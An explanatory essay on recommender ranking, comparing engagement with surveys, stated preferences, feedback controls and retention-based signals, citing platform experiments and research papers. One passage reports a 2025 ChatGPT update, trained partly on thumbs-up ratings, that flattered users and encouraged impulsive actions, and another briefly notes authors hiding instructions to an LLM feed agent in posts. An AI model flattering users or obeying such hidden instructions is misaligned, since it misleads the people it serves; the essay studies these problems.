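Inferring what users value from their behaviour requires a "normative assumption" about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. In the feed model, the assumption is that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. If the platform also assumes that people who leave at a pause do so because system 2 has had enough, then data on pauses can show that gossip is more moreish than science, but not that system 2 is the right judge. Ranking for enrichment requires an assumption about how immediate appeal and lasting value each affect choice. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they value.

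### Objections and replies

Defenders of engagement can appeal to revealed preference, the idea that choices are better evidence than opinions. The Facebook study seems open to this objection, because participants might have hidden a preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They add that hiding a preference would have required keeping a running tally of ratings, and that the same motive should have distorted the answers about suggested friends. These last two points are weaker, because people can rate every post from another group a little generously without keeping a tally, and they have little reason to be polite when asked how familiar someone is.

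The first film experiment is a better answer because it compares choices with other choices. People with less time favoured their own group more, although the researchers had assigned the names at random. If haste can change what people choose, anyone told to "trust their choices" still has to decide which choices to trust.

Slower choices don't necessarily deserve more trust than quick ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when people have practised in a predictable environment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. The researchers who use reflective preferences as their standard don't claim to have found people's true preferences, and Agan and colleagues say nobody can know those for certain.

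A recommender can do better without settling whether the impulsive or the reflective self is right. It can identify the content on which the two disagree and treat behaviour there as weaker evidence of what the user values. A pantry that restocked fruit as usual but was slower to restock Doritos would already be an improvement. Respecting reflection also does not mean banning pleasures, since the pantry owner's solution was to keep a few small bags.

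A more political worry is paternalism, because a company that decides its users don't really want what they click on is starting to choose for them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept this in at least one case. People tend to explore less than they would like, so a system that learns from their past choices offers too little variety. To correct this, it would have to recommend things that users' behaviour suggests they don't want.

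One defence of correcting for users' behaviour is that the standard is still the user's own considered view, not the company's idea of what is good for them. Ranking by engagement also determines what people see. But the defence works only if the company has inferred the user's view correctly, and behaviour alone can't confirm that. The defence is much stronger when users can accept or refuse the correction, as with break reminders they choose to switch on.

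Inferring mental states can also be intrusive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest correcting the bias in Facebook's feed by collecting the race or religion of the friend who posted. A record of what each person finds hard to resist would be as useful to a company for exploiting that weakness as for protecting the person from it.

A platform can reduce its need for sensitive data by studying a small sample of users. Agan and colleagues propose asking some users what they want to see, learning which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than those answers would justify, and adjusting everyone's ranking accordingly. This doesn't require an explicit record of anyone's race or religion. But it can correct a bias against a group only if the platform's other data indirectly reveal who belongs to that group, so the platform still infers things users never told it.

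## Asking users: surveys, ratings and stated preferences

When a platform can't tell from users' behaviour what they value, it can ask them. Survey answers are a non-engagement signal (evidence of value other than ordinary reactions), and some platforms have used them in ranking for years. Arab News reported in 2017 that YouTube had begun that January to use a huge, continuing survey to promote videos that people would count among the best they had recently watched.

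YouTube dealt with misleading clicks in 2012 by adding watch time to its ranking, which immediately cut views by 20 per cent. But YouTube acknowledged in a 2021 post about its recommender that people also spend hours on videos they later regret watching. The company therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and measures "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that earn four or five. YouTube still lists these surveys among its main signals.

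### From a few answers to a score for every item

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, explain how Google researchers turned survey answers into a training signal on a large commercial platform, which they don't name. The process has four steps:

1. The platform picks an item that a user has recently consumed and asks how satisfying it was, from one to five. People answer about 2 per cent of these surveys, so there is only one rating for every few thousand recorded reactions.
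2. A model learns from the ratings to predict how likely a given user is to give a given item four or five. It uses the person's history, the item, its creator and the time spent on it.
3. The model makes the same prediction for everything else that people consumed.
4. Engineers combine the prediction with engagement, and train the recommender to maximise the result.

A platform can also add the prediction directly to the ranking score, with its own weight, as with the "worth my time" prediction in the example of posts A and B.

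The way engineers combine the two numbers matters a great deal. The table shows two videos, with invented figures.

| | Minutes watched | Predicted chance of 4 or 5 stars | Minutes × chance | Same, but zero if the chance is below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
| Video B | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Simple multiplication still favours video A because it holds attention for longer. When Christakopoulou and colleagues tried multiplication, people spent less time on unsatisfying items but not significantly more on satisfying ones. The version with a cut-off at 0.75 improved both.

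They tested that version on live users for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent. These gains are small, but the change affected only one of several models that gather candidates for the feed. A separate prediction model determined which engagement counted as satisfied, so the result partly shows that two satisfaction models make similar predictions. Dislikes also fell by 1.11 per cent and dismissals by 3.03 per cent, which is better evidence because the new model hadn't been trained to predict those reactions.

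Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that five of the seven platforms at a workshop they held already used surveys about individual items. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at around 0.2, so the predictions explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers. Predictions this weak can still improve a feed over millions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to whether one user will value one post.

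### Who answers, and what they are asked

The 2 per cent who answer aren't a random sample. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that people were more likely to answer a survey when they were satisfied. Suppose a platform sends out 10,000 surveys, half of them about videos people liked. If people answer 3 per cent of the surveys about videos they liked and 1 per cent of the others, the platform receives 150 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable. It would conclude that people like 75 per cent of what they watch, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

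To correct for this, the Google team trained a second model to predict how likely each person was to answer, and gave more weight to answers from people who were less likely to respond. In the example, an answer with a 1 per cent chance of arriving would count three times as much as one with a 3 per cent chance, which cancels out the difference in response rates. In a live test, this reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, with the largest drop among people who rarely answer surveys and a slight rise among those who answer most often.

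This correction works only for differences that show up in the platform's data about the user, the item and the situation. If two people look identical in the data and only the happier one answers, the model cannot correct for the other's missing answer.

Wording also affects survey answers. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that asking whether a post makes you angry often gave quite different results from asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get any answer below four on a five-point scale. "Worth your time", for example, is too low a bar to separate good posts from excellent ones. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly flattering options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

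A company can also choose the question to get the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company could look for an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting controversial content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The question may well have been a good way to find misinformation, but choosing it for that reason weakens the claim that the ranking simply follows what users say they want.

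### One trusted signal as an anchor

Some kinds of behaviour are closer to a survey answer than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button as an "anchor", a signal whose meaning is assumed. They assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value, then estimated what other behaviour implies about whether a user values a tweet from how often that behaviour occurs with a press of the button.

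Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then they didn't value about a tenth of those, so there is about a 90 per cent chance that someone who replies to a notification valued it.

This calculation goes wrong when people need to look at something before they reject it. Suppose they press the button on 1.4 per cent of the notifications they open. Dividing by 2 per cent suggests that 70 per cent of the opened notifications were unwanted, so opening a notification looks like a sign of dislike. But if people who have opened an unwanted notification press the button 4 per cent of the time, only 35 per cent were unwanted.

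The researchers encountered this problem in three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour. Without any information about behaviour, the assumed probability is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Ignoring the link between opening and rejecting | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
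| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The method replaces weights that engineers would otherwise choose by hand, and it can also account for combinations of behaviour. A long session gave a probability of 0.906 when it followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 0.641 when it followed a click inside the app, presumably because the person was already using Twitter.

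But the estimates depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how often people reject what they don't value, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this as a rough heuristic. They checked that the order of the behaviours looked sensible, but didn't report whether the estimates matched survey answers or whether a feed ranked this way served people better. The reply figure is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that people often reply in anger, since someone annoyed by a tweet may reply without thinking to press "See less often".

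The choice of anchor is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The team rejected likes as the anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

Surveys can help interpret behaviour even if nobody tries to predict individual answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about everyday experiences such as speeding through a disappointing video. Many described carrying on with something after realising they didn't want it. The researchers call this tolerance, and in a log it looks like interest. When a video platform with millions of users began treating signs of tolerance differently from signs of interest, the share of people returning the next day rose by up to 0.67 per cent.

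### What platforms have found

In their review, Cunningham and colleagues combine the experience of 18 workshop participants, mostly from large platforms, with published studies and leaked company documents. They believe that non-engagement signals have "much unrealized potential". Outsiders cannot check much of what the participants reported, but the participants had access to experiments that outsiders rarely see.

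Evidence from platforms gives little support to simply dropping engagement. Several platforms kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. In a 2020 experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Adding other signals to engagement is more promising.

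One such signal is quality, which here means a score that an item gets regardless of who is looking at it, such as how informative it is or how likely it is to be clickbait. Participants often found that more engaging items had lower quality, especially in politics and health. Giving weight to quality therefore tends to cost engagement at first, but two experiments suggest that the loss can be temporary:

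- Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active overall than other users.
- YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

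A company that judged these changes by a two-week test would have made the wrong choice both times.

There is less evidence on surveys. Several platforms said that predicted answers to at least one of their questions correlated with long-term retention, but answers to other questions did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of such a link. There is better evidence that surveys change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

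### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far Twitter's ranking matched its users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

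The table shows how the engagement feed differs from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
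| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Authors' hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than a plain list of recent political tweets.

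The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and took the ten highest-scoring tweets out of the twenty or so available, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

It also had a serious drawback. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and almost all of the fall in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. This feed and the engagement feed also did not differ significantly in how their tweets made readers feel about either side.

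This contrasts with the Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, where people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than the feed did. In politics, stated preferences seem to favour one's own side more. If so, political favouritism isn't only a product of system 1, and asking people to reflect won't remove it.

Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell sharply without the feed filling up with tweets from the reader's own side. But this feed no longer follows stated preferences alone, because the researchers chose to count hostility as bad.

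Nobody used the simulated feed, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A real platform could choose from many more and might find civil tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study can't show how either feed would affect them over months.

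### Approval in the moment

A survey about an item usually captures how someone feels right after seeing it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a platform that trains on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and treats them as a measure of the immediate experience. A user could truthfully answer yes for thirty videos in a row and still regret the evening, because the question doesn't cover what else they could have done with the time.

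Platforms can ask broader questions, but changes in ranking hardly affect the answers. When Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in well-being between users who had the change and those who had gone six months without it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically shift such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Feeds may still affect people's lives, but well-being surveys are too noisy to guide everyday decisions. Questions about a whole visit, asked when the person next opens the app, may be a useful compromise.

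OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows how misleading users' immediate approval can be. Like a recommender system, the chatbot is trained to maximise signals that include users' reactions. In an update completed on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

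OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company overruled them because the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Its A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, and people who enjoyed being flattered were unlikely to report it as a fault. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such doubts, even when the test results are good.

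The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI's early view was that several changes that each looked beneficial had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, which said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode and judge it by later outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. They accept that this is difficult, because a company would have to follow up with people for weeks and would get far fewer answers to train on. A feed that used delayed questions would also get fewer, though more meaningful, answers.

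### Unequal feedback

Some kinds of content also draw more feedback than others. Suppose two videos are equally good, but 10 per cent of viewers react to one because it is controversial, while only 1 per cent react to the other. A system that learns from reactions will collect data on the controversial video ten times as fast.

Which video gains from this depends on the algorithm. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) analyses algorithms that learn by trying different options and are guaranteed to do nearly as well in the long run as always choosing the best one. It proves that when an item draws feedback more often, some of these algorithms show it more, some show it less and others show it about as often as before. For instance, an algorithm that keeps testing items whose value is still uncertain might show the quiet video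 more often because each showing reveals so little.

A platform could therefore choose the right objective and still accidentally promote controversial content because of how its algorithm learns. Random surveys reduce the problem because the platform decides which items to ask about, but they don't remove it if people are more willing to answer questions about some subjects than others.

### Controls and whether they work

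Controls such as "Not interested", muting and blocking let people say what they want without waiting for a survey, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that no more than a few per cent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) studied about 7,600 users who could report unwanted videos and found that 60 per cent reported no more than one in a thousand of the videos they saw. The option took several steps to reach, which probably put people off.

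Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are happy with what they get. Meta found that only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but 35 per cent left the numbers hidden when the company hid them by default. One platform at the workshop increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent or prompting people to use them.

The best evidence so far on whether a control changes its user's own feed comes from the TikTok test by Kaplan and colleagues. Pressing "Not Interested" reduced a topic's presence in the feed much more than skipping its videos did. But the test used automated accounts that pressed the button every time, which few people would do.

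Rare signals can also improve the feed for people who never use the controls. In 2022, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to train a model that predicted dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. People used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, but after the change they became 3.3 per cent more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

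Pooling the signals allows abuse, because people can report or block posts to hide them from others. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to users who seem to be part of organised campaigns.

### Preferences stated in words

A button press shows that someone disliked a post but not why. Instagram's Your Algorithm feature lets people edit a list of topics they want to see more or less of. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports that Instagram began testing the feature on short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and brought it to the main feed in June. Hutchinson expects the feature to be good publicity but cites no test of how much it changes what people see.

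Instagram creates the initial list from each person's past activity, so the list still reflects only behaviour for people who don't edit it. Topics are also a crude way to describe what someone values. A person might want political news without the insults, or celebrity gossip at the weekend but not during work.

Language models could handle requests like these. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used...* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes personal agents that would keep a written description of what the user wants, which the user could read and correct. The agent would search the web and several social networks, check items against the description and what the user had recently seen, and put together a feed. Because it would judge items by their content, it wouldn't need a record of millions of people's clicks.

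This would also remove a weakness of ordinary controls, which leave people signalling their wishes to a system that still maximises engagement, because the agent's objective would be to follow the description. Technical problems remain, including finding good candidates without a platform's data, limiting the cost of running the models and stopping authors from hiding instructions to the agent in their posts, though Lazar and colleagues consider them solvable. They also warn that platforms could instead add language models to their existing systems and go on collecting the same data.

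A more basic difficulty is getting people to say what they want. Workshop participants doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Even with a written description, the agent still has to handle changes of mind. If someone asks for less gossip and then requests some at midnight, the agent must decide which of two clear requests to follow.

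## Long-term returns: using repeat visits as evidence of value

Most people never answer a survey or press a feedback button, but every user of a platform repeatedly decides whether to come back. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose inferring utility from these decisions. They reason that people keep returning for weeks or months to a service that is useful to them, whereas an evening of clickbait may bring them back the next morning but has no lasting effect on whether they return.

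Kleinberg and colleagues model a feed user who keeps visiting as long as visits are worthwhile and then quits entirely. Agarwal and colleagues instead let the rate of visits rise and fall gradually, so a platform can learn from users who still visit.

### How one visit leads to the next

The method uses a Hawkes process, a model of events that make further events more likely. Earthquakes are the classic case, because each one raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. Here the events are visits. Each user has a base rate of visits that would happen anyway, and every session adds a temporary boost that fades with time. The boost has an impulsive part and a part that comes from utility:

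visit rate = μ + sum over past sessions of [ I × β₁ × e^(−β₁t) + U × β₂ × e^(−β₂t) ]

In this formula, μ is the base rate and t is the time since the session. I is the average number of further visits that the session directly triggers through impulse, and U is the average number it directly triggers through its utility. The impulsive effect decays at rate β₁ and the utility effect at rate β₂. The crucial assumption is that the impulsive effect fades faster (β₁ > β₂). Agarwal and colleagues justify this by suggesting that people get bored with content that offers only instant gratification.

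I and U depend on what the user saw. The model assigns each user two sets of tastes, one for moreish content and one for useful content, and compares both with the average content of the session. After estimating these tastes from the timing of visits, the platform ranks items only by the user's taste for useful content. Likes and viewing time can help describe the items, but they are not used to estimate what the user values.

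Suppose the impulsive effect fades at a rate of 2 per day, halving about every eight hours, and the utility effect fades at 0.1 per day, halving about every week. A session of moreish content has an impulsive strength of 0.6 and a utility strength of 0.1, while a session of useful content has the reverse. Each session therefore triggers 0.7 further visits in total. The table shows how much each session adds to the visit rate, in visits per day.

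| Time since the session | After moreish content | After useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 1 day | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 2 days | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| 5 days | 0.006 | 0.036 |

A moreish session triggers 0.53 return visits within the first day and only 0.05 after the first week, compared with 0.14 and 0.30 for a useful session. After about a day and a half, the useful session triggers visits at the higher rate. A platform can tell the two apart by when the visits happen, but not by how many there are.

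### What the proof requires

As the example shows, the timing of visits can separate I from U, whereas session length could not separate span from moreishness. Agarwal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the parameters are "identifiable", meaning that no two different sets of values produce the same pattern of visits. They also prove that the standard estimation method, which picks the values that make the observed visits most likely, gets closer to the true values as data accumulate.

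Some of the conditions are mild. The two decay rates must differ, and the user must have seen sufficiently varied content. It is harder to ensure that what a user sees in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before. Most recommenders update after every visit, so someone who came yesterday will usually see a different feed from someone who didn't.

The proof shows that data can separate a fast effect from a slow one. It can't establish that the slow effect is utility, because the claim that this effect reflects what users value is a normative assumption.

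The paper's experiments used simulated users whose visits followed the model. Each of the 1,000 items was described by ten numbers, and sessions contained one to six items chosen at random. With decay rates of 4 and 1, the estimates approached the true values as the data grew. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could hardly distinguish the two kinds of taste. The error fell sharply as the gap between the rates widened, and levelled off once the impulsive effect faded about four times as fast as the other.

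A further test compared the method's ten highest-ranked items with the ten that an engagement ranking would choose, where engagement was modelled as the sum of the user's impulsive and useful tastes. The method reached the highest utility possible in the simulation, while the engagement ranking achieved little more than half of that when the two tastes conflicted even slightly. The engagement ranking did better when the tastes agreed, or when most available items were useful anyway.

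These results are unsurprising, since the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes. A bigger worry is that the test of decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar people, but the platform would have to know in advance whose tastes are alike.

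### Why more visits need not mean more utility

Ranking by the utility inferred from visits is different from maximising visits. If the moreish content in the example had an impulsive strength of 0.7 instead of 0.6, it would trigger 0.8 visits in total, and a platform maximising visits would prefer it to the useful content, which triggers 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its number of daily users by making sessions so engaging that impulse keeps bringing people back.

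The number of visits still matters to users, because they get no benefit from a useful service they never open. An item that is both moreish and fairly useful may bring them more utility over a year than the most useful item, if it leads to more visits. The paper leaves open how a platform should balance moreishness and usefulness.

Companies mostly pursue the simpler goal of retention, or keeping users coming back. Few, if any, have published attempts to separate impulsive returns from considered ones, but their work on retention shows how hard it is to optimise for returns of any kind.

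### Noise, delay and credit

Retention varies so much for unrelated reasons that the effect of a better ranking is hard to see. Suppose 60 per cent of users return in a given week and a change raises this to 60.06 per cent, a relative gain of 0.1 per cent. By a standard rule of thumb, a company would need nearly 11 million users in each arm of an A/B test to have a good chance of detecting it.

A single recommendation has only a small effect on whether someone keeps returning, which makes that effect hard to measure. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compares the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifelong health. If someone is still happily listening to a podcast after 60 days, the cause may be the recommendation that introduced it, a later reminder, or a playlist that kept the person on the app. The first recommendation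 may also have been worthwhile only because the app recommended the podcast again later.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions lead to the greatest total reward over time, seems well suited to this problem, but in practice the "long term" is often only minutes. Maystre and colleagues describe a YouTube system that maximised viewing time until the end of a session. They also describe a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4, which gives an effective horizon of fewer than two recommendations, and a product recommender with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten.

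Maystre and colleagues extended the horizon to 60 days for podcasts on Spotify, the audio streaming service, by making a strong assumption about how recommendations work. They assumed that a recommendation matters in the long run mainly because it helps a listener form a habit with that particular show. The system then needs three estimates:

1. How is this person likely to respond to the recommendation now?
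2. How would that response change their history with the show?
3. How much more would they listen to the show over the next 60 days as a result?

Suppose a listener has a 20 per cent chance of trying show A, which would add two days of listening, and a 10 per cent chance of trying show B, which would add ten. A system that maximised immediate plays would recommend A, but recommending B would add more listening on average, 1 day (0.1 × 10) compared with 0.4 days (0.2 × 2). Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people were most likely to try were often not the ones they would keep listening to.

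In one A/B test, this approach raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days among the users it affected. In offline experiments, the assumption about habits cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a general-purpose method. However, the system ignores what a recommendation does to the rest of a person's listening, so a show that merely replaced another would look like a success. A larger test did find improvements across the whole app.

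The Spotify result is strong evidence that planning further ahead changes what a recommender should choose. It is weaker evidence about utility, because the outcome measured is still listening time. Someone may listen to a podcast every morning for two months out of habit and feel at the end that they got little from it.

Waiting 60 days for each result is impractical when new shows come out all the time. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) instead forecasts the result, using a model trained on older shows for which the full 60 days of listening are known. The model learns how early behaviour relates to the final outcome, then updates its forecast for each new show as the days pass. It combines more than 50 early signals and estimates how uncertain each forecast is.

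The system draws a plausible value for each show from its current forecasts and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with uncertain forecasts sometimes get a high value, so the system tries them and learns more about them. Zhang and colleagues report that an A/B test showed large benefits from using partial results this way. The method is now a core part of Spotify's recommender.

The opposite approach is to accept the delay and run a long holdout experiment. The company leaves a random group of users on a different system for months or years, as in Facebook's test of quality scores. This is the most direct way to find out whether a change affects returns. But it evaluates the change as a whole, so the ranking system can't use it to learn which of a thousand posts made someone come back. The length of these experiments also limits how many a company can run.

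### Signals that stand in for retention

Many companies look for signals within a session that predict return visits. Medical researchers do the same when they use cholesterol levels to judge a treatment for heart disease. Maystre and colleagues mention one large video service that trained its recommender on measures such as diversity, repeated viewing and persistent interest in a topic, and improved some longer-term outcomes.

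*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, chose its signals. The researchers studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They looked for what distinguished the 4 per cent or so who then became regular users, defined as being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They started with 174 measures of behaviour and expanded them to about 1,000 by combining them.

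After the researchers compared each person's rate of clicking with that person's own recent average, clicks and brief looks at many kinds of content predicted that people were less likely to become regular users. Before this adjustment, these signals had seemed positive, but people who see more items also click more. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs both before and after the adjustment. The model was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

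Pinterest then trained its ranking to favour images that lead to further saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. In an A/B test, the number of people using the service each week rose by about 0.1 per cent. Pinterest also added a penalty for images that people open and abandon within one second. The home feed's overall figures improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. Some of the extra activity on the home feed had also displaced activity in other parts of the app.

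The researchers found that a cut-off of half a second suited these less active users better. A month-long test with separate cut-offs for the two groups showed positive trends in returns for both.

Wang and colleagues justify their signals by showing that deeper actions go with longer sessions, and longer sessions with a quicker return. They acknowledge that this evidence is observational. People who already like Pinterest probably take deeper actions, stay longer and return sooner anyway. The typical difference in return time was also small, with people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes coming back about 2.2 hours sooner than others. In Agarwal's model, the impulsive effect would be expected to bring people back a few hours sooner, so the association between session length and return time is weak evidence of utility. The two-week outcome used to select the signals is better evidence.

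Counting a narrower kind of return also makes credit easier to assign. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) points out that if someone comes back for a completely different purpose, it would be wrong to credit their last session. It therefore focuses on people returning to items they had saved, and ranks items higher if people are likely to save and revisit them.

### Choosing weights for retention

A platform can also keep its predictions unchanged and search for the weights on them that bring people back. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* at the Indian social media company ShareChat, whose ranking combined predictions of nine kinds of behaviour. They gave 4.5 million users slightly different random weights and recorded the results over three weeks. To estimate how a new set of weights would perform, they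 counted most heavily the users whose random weights were closest to it, and they used a cautious estimate to avoid being misled by luck.

Retention was too noisy to learn from. The range of plausible effects for the new weights extended to a gain of 300 per cent, which no ranking change could achieve. The researchers replaced retention with a combination of other measures that had best agreed with the company's main goals in past A/B tests. They then tested the resulting weights on two short-video platforms, with 6.4 million and 10 million users, for two weeks each. The table shows the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the changes.

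| Measure | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Users who returned the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Users with many positive interactions | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| The combined measure used for training | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The combined measure improved on both platforms, but retention clearly improved only on the second. On the first, the new weights increased the number of heavy users but did not detectably change how many people came back.

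Jeunen and colleagues also measured "retention" over a much shorter period than long-term returns cover, by counting the people who used the app the following day. In the example with decay rates of 2 and 0.1, a moreish session at noon triggers an average of 0.20 visits during the next calendar day, and a useful session triggers 0.09. A platform that maximised next-day returns would choose the moreish content, even though useful content brings back far more people after a week.

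### Do people return to what is good for them?

This work would do little for users if people kept returning to things they would rather give up. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model, defining it as cases where a person's visits no longer depend on how earlier sessions went. They accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. But they cite research that found a positive correlation between utility and retention, and they expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement on the whole.

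One experiment gives some reason to doubt that repeat visits are evidence of value. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), which Agarwal and colleagues cite as evidence of impulsive use, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid some of them to spend less time on social media, YouTube and web browsers for 20 days. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during that period. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

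Use stayed lower after the temporary payment ended, which suggests that part of people's earlier use was habit, with one day's use leading to the next. If they had used these apps only because each visit was worthwhile, the payment should have had little lasting effect. The economists also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own future use. These participants were not paid to set limits, but the tool still reduced their use by 22 minutes a day. People who were content with how much they used their phones would have had little reason to set limits that affected them. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

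Habits are a serious problem for Agarwal's method because they can last for weeks. Suppose a worthless game has an impulsive strength of 0.1 and creates a habit with a strength of 0.6, which fades at 0.1 per day. Visits to the game would follow exactly the same pattern as visits to the useful content in the earlier example, so the method would recommend the game as highly as the useful content, however much data it had.

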